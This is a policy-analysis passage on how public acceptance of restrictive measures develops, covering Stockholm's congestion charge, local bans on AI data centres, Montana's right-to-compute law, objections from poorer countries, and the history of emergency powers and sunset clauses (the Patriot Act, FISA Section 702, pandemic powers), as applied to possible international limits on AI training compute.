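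### Stockholm's congestion charge

People in Stockholm came to like a road toll that most of them had opposed. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce tolls. The mayor had to break that promise when the Green Party demanded a trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government.

Stockholm tested a congestion charge from January 3 to July 31, 2006. Drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed into or out of the inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, reports that traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 per cent and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent. Among people with an opinion, support had fallen from 43 per cent in 2004 to 34 per cent just before the trial. Four months into the trial, it was 53 per cent. Most of the traffic came back when the trial ended,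 so residents had experienced the city with and without the charge when they voted in September, and 53 per cent voted to keep it. Support reached 68 per cent by 2011.

The result depended on whose votes counted. About half the surrounding municipalities also held referendums, and Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues report in *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2012) that the combined vote went against the charge. That total exaggerates the opposition, because the municipalities that chose to vote were more hostile to the charge than the rest. But commuters from outside the city had to pay the charge without having a binding vote on it.

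Eliasson's six surveys show that people changed their minds only in small part because they saw the charge working. By 2010 and 2011, belief in the benefits had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, but support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid often, support rose from 15 to 53 per cent.

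People also adapted without noticing. Private car trips across the boundary fell by around 30 per cent, but the changes drivers reported implied a fall of only 5 to 10 per cent. Many forgot that they had ever opposed the charge. In 2006, 29 per cent of survey respondents said they had become more positive about it that year, but in 2007 only 13 per cent remembered having done so.

Eliasson suggests several explanations for the rise in acceptance. One is that people generally prefer whatever already exists, which was free roads before the trial and quicker roads with a charge after it. People may also stop resisting something they regard as inevitable. Both tendencies would increase acceptance of a harmful limit as much as a useful one, so a rise in acceptance after a limit begins is poor evidence that the limit was justified.

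### When acceptance follows introduction

| City | Support before the charge | Support afterwards | What voters decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 34% | 53% after four months, 68% by 2011 | Kept it after a trial |
| London | 39% | 53.5% | No referendum |
| Gothenburg | 33% | 50% | Voted to end it in 2014, but the council kept it |
| New York City | 32% | 42% after two months | No referendum |
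| Edinburgh | A minority | Never introduced | Rejected it in 2005 |

The London and Gothenburg figures come from *Controversial policies*, a review by van Wee, Annema and van Barneveld (2023). They expected support to grow after other unpopular transport measures, such as parking restrictions and taxes on flying, but found hardly any academic studies that had checked this, except for road pricing. The evidence may also be biased towards success, because governments often abandon unpopular measures before anyone can find out whether people would get used to them. T&E, a European environmental group, pointed out in *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* that Edinburgh's residents voted before they could try the charge.

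The Hill's *New York support for congestion pricing rises as Trump moves against policy* presents the rise among city voters as a big swing, but some of the change may come from the poll's wording. NY1 (2025) reports that the pollster asked in December about bringing in a $9 toll and in March about keeping or eliminating it. In the suburbs, 48 per cent still wanted to eliminate the toll and 30 per cent wanted to keep it. By June, voters across the state favoured ending it by 44 to 37 per cent, a slightly wider margin than in May, according to Siena College (2025). The toll still stayed in place. Trotter (2026), in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*, describes how the state's governor first paused the plan, then revived it at a lower price and ended up celebrating its first anniversary.

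Governments cannot easily win support for a policy in advance by telling people that they will come to accept it. *How Malleable Are Pro-environmental Preferences?* describes an experiment in Luxembourg in which researchers told people that support for congestion charges tends to grow after the charges begin. This had little or no effect on their attitudes, but telling them how the government would use the revenue from a carbon tax had a large positive effect.

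The French carbon tax was four years old when the protests began, so familiarity is clearly not enough for people to accept a tax. One difference is that the Stockholm charge stayed about the same for years, which gave people time to adjust, while the French tax kept rising. Drivers in Stockholm also had good public transport and could see the emptier roads, while people in rural France could not see the tax's effect on the climate.

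Limits on AI chips could resemble the French tax more than the Stockholm charge, because governments would have to keep tightening them as algorithms improved. A trial would also be less informative. Lighter traffic over six months can show that a congestion charge works, but most people already expect the next six months to pass without an AI catastrophe, so the absence of one would be almost no evidence that the limits had worked.

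### Opposition to AI data centres

Opposition to data centres could be the first large popular movement to slow the growth of AI. Since August 2025, towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia, North Carolina and elsewhere have temporarily banned new data centres. By March 2026, at least 11 states were considering similar measures, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

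That month Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. The Senate text covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as those above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need. The pause would last until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions and expressly lifted it.

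The bill opens with warnings about catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but most of its conditions concern other issues. One condition is that the government review AI products before release, partly to ensure that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". The others require that workers share the gains from AI and that new data centres create union jobs, receive no subsidies, do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and have the approval of affected communities.

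Even as a safety measure, the moratorium bill would restrict construction more than capability. If each H100 chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, an existing 20-megawatt site could run about 14,000 of them. At half speed, they would take about 17 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the superintelligence bill would pause training. The moratorium would let such a site keep running, though it would make much larger training runs harder over time.

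Local campaigners have more immediate concerns. Noor reports that power costs have risen by as much as 267 per cent in five years in some areas with many data centres, and that using water for cooling is controversial in drought-prone places. Residents also object to diesel fumes and the loss of farmland. In a February 2026 poll, people choosing between randomly paired concerns about data centres picked the cost of utilities 64 per cent of the time. The environmental group Food and Water Watch organized more than 200 groups to call for a national moratorium, citing electricity bills and the climate.

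These are good reasons to oppose a data centre, but they are weak evidence that people would accept a worldwide limit on AI. Residents of a county that turns away a data centre can still use every AI service, because the company will build somewhere else. They avoid the noise and the higher bills and give up mainly some tax revenue and construction work. Under a global limit, the company could not build elsewhere, and residents would also lose whatever better medicines or cheaper services more computing would have brought.

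Many objections to data centres would also disappear if companies changed their plans. In March 2026 technology executives pledged at the White House to protect households from higher electricity bills. Critics call the pledges unenforceable. But if a company did pay for its own power plant, recycle its water and build on an old industrial site, someone worried about bills and water might stop objecting, while someone worried about superintelligence would still object. A survey could separate these groups by asking opponents whether they would accept the same data centre 500 miles away.

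Local bans on data centers might still slow AI, and people who fear superintelligence can reasonably join a campaign motivated by electricity bills. But the alliance could be relied on much less to support a treaty that lasted decades and required inspections. Agreeing to block a data center does not commit its members to letting an international agency decide how much computing the world may have.

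### The right to compute

In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a "right to compute" law, which treats owning and using computers as part of the rights to property and free expression. Any state or local restriction on the lawful private use of computing must be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, has since adopted a version for other states to copy.

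The law allows restrictions that serve compelling interests, which include preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centre buildings. It also requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to have a plan for managing the risks. A federal law such as the moratorium would override this one.

The law's main effect would be on rules meant to prevent a danger that nobody has yet seen. Almost any judge would agree that preventing mass death is a compelling interest, but the "demonstrably" requirement would be hard to meet because nobody can yet demonstrate how large the risk is. Supporters would say the law is meant to make a government produce evidence before it restricts what people do with their own machines. That is valuable protection from officials' discretion for someone with one computer at home. But the law gives the same protection to a company with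 100,000 chips, whose mistakes could harm many people besides its owners.

The passage of such a law is also weak evidence of public opinion. Legislators voted for a general principle when few of their constituents had faced any restriction on computing. Many people could support a right to compute because they think it protects their laptops, and also support a local ban on data centres because they think it protects their water.

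### The objection from poorer countries

People in countries with few data centres object to a worldwide halt to construction for a different reason. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialized for AI. A halt would leave those 32 with nearly all of the capacity and prevent the others from building any.

Poorer countries have objected to environmental limits for more than 50 years. At the first large UN conference on the environment, in Stockholm in 1972, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi asked whether poverty and need were not the greatest polluters. Today the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the average Indian for about 2. Halving both would leave the American with 7 tonnes and the Indian with 1. An equal percentage cut preserves the inequality and is harder on the person who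 has less to spare.

The 1992 UN climate convention gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 accordingly set binding targets only for richer countries. Poorer countries considered this fair, but American senators saw it as an advantage for competitors. The US Senate had voted 95–0 that summer against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

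Whether a limit on AI would preserve inequality depends on what it limits. A halt to building data centres mainly restricts countries that have none, while a ceiling on training compute mainly restricts the leaders, since hardly anyone in Kenya or Peru is close to training a model above 10²⁴ operations. Other countries could catch up to the ceiling while the leaders stood still, so Scher and colleagues' plan is less vulnerable to this objection than a halt to building data centres. But countries without data centres would still depend on foreign companies and governments for access to existing models, which would leave them at the mercy of those suppliers in Pettit's sense.

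The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would do more to preserve inequality. It would ban the export of chips for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those it requires of the United States. Read literally, the Act would require a poor country to have rules on job losses, union labour, local approval and advance review of AI products before it could import the chips. The ban would begin as soon as the Act took effect, before the United States had passed such laws itself, and Americans could keep using their existing data centres.

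Supporters of a strict global halt can reply that superintelligence might kill people in poor countries too, and that they have had even less say in the risk than Americans. This is a strong reason to include them in the decision, but it does not justify asking them to bear the same burden, since the companies creating the danger are almost all in the United States and China.

People in poorer countries sometimes support limits. In Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' survey, 70 per cent of respondents in India supported a carbon tax with equal cash payments, compared with 34 per cent in the United States. The Indian sample came from people who were online and leaned towards the urban middle class, so it probably overstates national support. Respondents were also judging a tax that would pay them money, which is very different from a freeze on economic expansion.

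Compensation has helped win agreement before. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund to help them switch to other chemicals. Every member of the UN has ratified the protocol. Similar payments on climate have some public support. In the high-income countries, 55 per cent of respondents favoured funding clean energy in low-income ones.

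Countries would be harder to compensate for limits on AI than for limits on refrigerant gases, because there is no equally good substitute. A factory could make refrigerators with a different gas, but a country that wants its own advanced AI industry needs the same chips that an agreement would control. Giving it those chips would create more sites to inspect and more places where chips could go missing. Richer countries could offer money or cheap access to existing models instead, but the recipients would have good reason to question whether the offer would last beyond the richer countries' next elections.

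## Whether emergency powers are given up

A government can make a limit easier to accept by promising that it is temporary. In the German lockdown experiment, the length of the restrictions mattered much more to people than their extent. Whether the public should believe such a promise depends on what governments have done with earlier emergency powers.

### The ratchet thesis

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments usually keep part of what they gain in a crisis. Government expands quickly during a war or depression and then shrinks, but it stays larger than before, so the next crisis enlarges it from a higher starting point. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. Econlib's *Government Growth* adds that wartime powers tend to survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. It gives the example of New York City's rent controls,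 which date from the Second World War.

The thesis is weaker for spending than for powers. US federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of GDP in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944, but fell back to about 11 per cent by 1948. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still had one of the world's largest governments by 1980, so crises cannot be the only reason governments grow.

Officials can keep a legal power with little effort and find a new use for it years later. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to control trade with wartime enemies. A 1976 law made each national emergency expire after a year unless the president renewed it, but renewal takes only a signature. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have kept it in force for more than 45 years.

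### Emergencies and democratic decline

Leftover powers are more worrying if governments use them to weaken democracy. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if, for example, 2 in 100 democracies would normally erode in a given year, 3.5 in 100 would do so during an emergency.

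The emergency may not have caused the extra cases. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and the crisis behind it can also damage democracy directly. An earlier draft, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 per cent and compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Cause and symptom are hard to separate in Turkey. After a failed coup in 2016, its government ruled under a state of emergency for two years and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, but it had been jailing journalists since long before the coup attempt.

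*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways that terrorism could harm democracy. It tentatively concludes that emergency powers matter less than the other two, populist politics and the growth of a repressive state apparatus. If that is right, a country that refused its government emergency powers would avoid only part of the damage.

Natural disasters allow a cleaner comparison because politicians can't cause events such as earthquakes. In *Emergencies* (2021), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored constitutions from 0 to 1 on the powers they give the executive in an emergency, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. Using data from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, they found that more people died in disasters of similar size where the executive had more of these powers. They estimated that a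 country scoring 0.4 would have roughly a sixth more deaths than one scoring 0.2.

Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But the link was no stronger when a government had actually declared an emergency, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Countries with such constitutions may handle disasters badly for other reasons. Even so, Bjørnskov and Voigt found no sign that suspending rights saved lives, which is a problem for anyone who claims it does.

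### What constitutional rules can prevent

Stricter rules do not always produce more restraint. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, about one in seven, unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. Unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency. Surprisingly, unlawful declarations were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve, perhaps because some governments skip an approval they are not sure of getting.

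The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely where the rule of law was stronger, perhaps because those governments had more rules to break, and where emergency clauses were more permissive.

Governments can also get round the rules. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, describe how Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, declared an emergency four days later, and then argued that parliament could not meet to confirm it. India imposed its national lockdown by executive decree, without declaring an emergency or involving parliament, so a rule that applies only to declared emergencies would not have constrained the government.

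Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that some emergencies outlast their causes because constitutions cover how an emergency begins far more thoroughly than how it must end. The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a power expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.

### American surveillance after 2001

Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to watch people and collect their records. Sunset clauses meant that some of the most controversial powers would expire unless Congress renewed them. In 2006, Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent. It kept extending the other two, along with a 2004 "lone wolf" power to watch foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to any group. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists six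 extensions by 2011. The Justice Department acknowledged in 2009 that it had never used the lone wolf power, but Congress still renewed it.

When Congress renewed Section 215 of the Patriot Act, most people did not know how the government was using it. The section let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the NSA used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including who called whom, when and for how long. A secret court that heard only the government's side had approved this. The public learned of it in 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. In January 2014, an independent federal board reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

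After that, the sunset clause had some effect. The three powers lapsed on June 1, 2015, and the next day Congress renewed them in a law that ended bulk collection. Agencies now had to name a specific person, account or device, though they could also get the records of that target's direct contacts. If Alice called Bob and Bob called Charles, an order naming Alice's number could cover both calls. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records after finding that phone companies had sent it data it had no right to hold. It stopped the programme soon afterwards. The powers expired in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal, but the government may still use them in investigations that began before then.

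Congress has since let a more important power expire, but the surveillance has continued. Section 702, which dates from 2008, lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search for these messages without a warrant.

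FISA Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. The immediate cause was Democrats' opposition to an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, because existing court orders remain valid until they run out. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains this rule. Two senior senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap. A month after the lapse, Congress seemed in no hurry to act, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

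By November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress took office. Senator Ron Wyden wants to require the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. He said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. The dispute was still unresolved in early December.

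### Pandemic powers

Governments gave up most of their pandemic powers much sooner. By May 10, 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency. The main temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, and the American federal emergencies ended in April and May 2023.

Many American states took away powers that officials had held before the pandemic. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with new laws that permanently weakened public health authority. Kentucky's legislature limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless it agreed to extend them. Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that a disaster declaration lasts only 21 days without the legislature's approval.

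Higgs had predicted in Reason that Covid-19 would enlarge government as earlier crises had. Spending gives his prediction some support, since the federal government kept paying for Covid-19 vaccines after the emergency ended, as Independent Institute points out. But in these states, the power to close businesses and keep people at home shrank. A governor facing a deadlier virus could therefore lose the power to respond in the middle of an outbreak.

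Hungary is an important exception. Its government declared an emergency in March 2020 under a constitutional clause that did not mention pandemics. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution to allow an emergency because of a war in a neighbouring country. The government declared one over the war in Ukraine just before the pandemic emergency ended, so ministers kept the power to rule by decree.

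| | American surveillance | Pandemic restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the limits | Hardly anyone before 2013 | Everyone |
| Evidence that the danger had passed | None that could settle the matter | Vaccination and falling deaths |
| How long the powers lasted | Over 18 years for Section 215, and almost as long for Section 702, with collection continuing | Two to three years in most democracies |
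| What pushed lawmakers to cut them back | A leak, and distrust of officials | Anger at the restrictions |

The contrast suggests that governments give up a power sooner when many people feel its effects and can see that the reason for it has gone. Two cases cannot prove this, and party politics also played a part, since Republican legislators passed most of the state laws. But the explanation also fits Hungary, where ruling by decree did not require keeping people at home. If it is right, making a technology control unobtrusive in order to make it acceptable has a drawback, because people are unlikely to demand the removal of a monitoring program that they have forgotten is on their phones.

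### Why a dangerous technology needs a different kind of sunset

A pandemic weakens as people become immune, but knowledge of how to make a weapon does not fade, and using it usually gets cheaper. Suppose governments banned AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations for five years. If the computing needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, during the ban. A run of about 4 × 10²¹ operations could then match one of 10²⁴, and their draft agreement would not even monitor a run that small. The danger would be easier to create than when the ban began, unless people had used the five years to develop protection against it.

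A fixed date is a poor way to end an emergency limit on personal freedom. If lawmakers always renew the limit, the date gives false reassurance, and if they let it lapse, the protection ends at an arbitrary time. The limit should end when a stated condition is met. For an engineered virus, that condition might be the ability to deliver a vaccine to most of the world within two months.

New York's rent controls show how a condition for ending emergency powers can fail. State law lets the city keep regulating rents only during a housing emergency, defined as a vacancy rate of 5 per cent or less. The city measures the rate about every three years and has never found it above that level. In 2023 it was 1.4 per cent. Many economists think the controls help to keep it low, because tenants with cheap leases rarely move. Similarly, an AI ban might never end if lifting it required researchers to show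 that advanced systems were safe, but the ban stopped them from building the systems they needed to study.

Outsiders also have to be able to check whether the condition has been met. Anyone can verify a vacancy rate or the speed of a vaccine programme, but a condition such as "safe enough" would leave the decision to whoever held the power. An agency whose budget depends on the limit has a reason to find that the danger remains.

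The powers used to enforce a limit can still have an expiry date. Governments could ban certain training runs until the condition for lifting the ban was met, while the authority to search homes or tap researchers' phones expired every two years unless lawmakers renewed it. If that authority lapsed, some violations might go undetected, but the training runs would remain illegal and inspectors could still visit declared data centres.

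### What the safeguards can do

Requiring a supermajority for renewal is the safeguard most likely to end a power. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that a terrorism emergency should need the support of 60 per cent of lawmakers after its first two months, then 70 and eventually 80 per cent. The Senate already has a similar rule, since most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to proceed, and the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* identifies this as one reason Section 702 lapsed. For national emergencies, however, it can take a supermajority to end the power. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

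Section 702 also shows the risk of a supermajority rule. A minority blocked the law over a dispute about one official. That is tolerable for a surveillance power, especially one that continues for months under old court orders, but it would be reckless for a ban that was the public's only protection against a catastrophe. Ackerman's rising threshold suits a temporary danger, but if the danger were permanent, it would almost guarantee that the protection ended. A supermajority rule therefore suits intrusive enforcement powers better than the ban itself.

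A narrow purpose protects people only if officials cannot reinterpret it. The word "relevant" in Section 215 of the Patriot Act sounded narrow, but the US government argued that all phone records were relevant because it might need to search any of them. Singapore's government said its contact-tracing system would only trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that police could also use the data, and had done so in a murder investigation. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes, which was still more than users had agreed to. Inspections that only count chips are safer in this respect because they don't collect extra information that officials could later use for other purposes.

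Independent audit has worked better when auditors publish their findings. The secret court approved bulk collection for years, but the board's public report helped discredit the practice within months. Outside pressure on the FBI also seems to have worked. By the bureau's own count, its searches for Americans' data under Section 702 fell by 94 per cent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But California Insider's *Spy Power Set to Lapse Amid Standoff Over Trump’s Intel Pick* reports that one member of Congress said in June 2026 that the FBI had no idea how many searches it had run. It also cites a 2025 inspector general's report that found better compliance but still called oversight critical. Auditors also need protection from the people they audit. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left too few members to begin new investigations.

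Shared international control would address a gap in national safeguards. The warrant requirement that Wyden wants would protect Americans but hardly any of the world's other 7.9 billion people, even though Section 702 exists to watch foreigners. An agency that answered to many countries would have less reason to favour the citizens of one. A single leader would also find it harder to prolong the agency's powers for personal advantage, as Hungary's government did with its state of emergency.

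The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some evidence about such an agency, which neither surveillance law nor the pandemic tested. Its original term was 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. There was little reason to let the treaty expire, since nuclear weapons were as dangerous as ever. But countries without the weapons had accepted inspections partly in return for a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Once the treaty was permanent, those countries could no longer threaten to let it expire, and many of them complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise.
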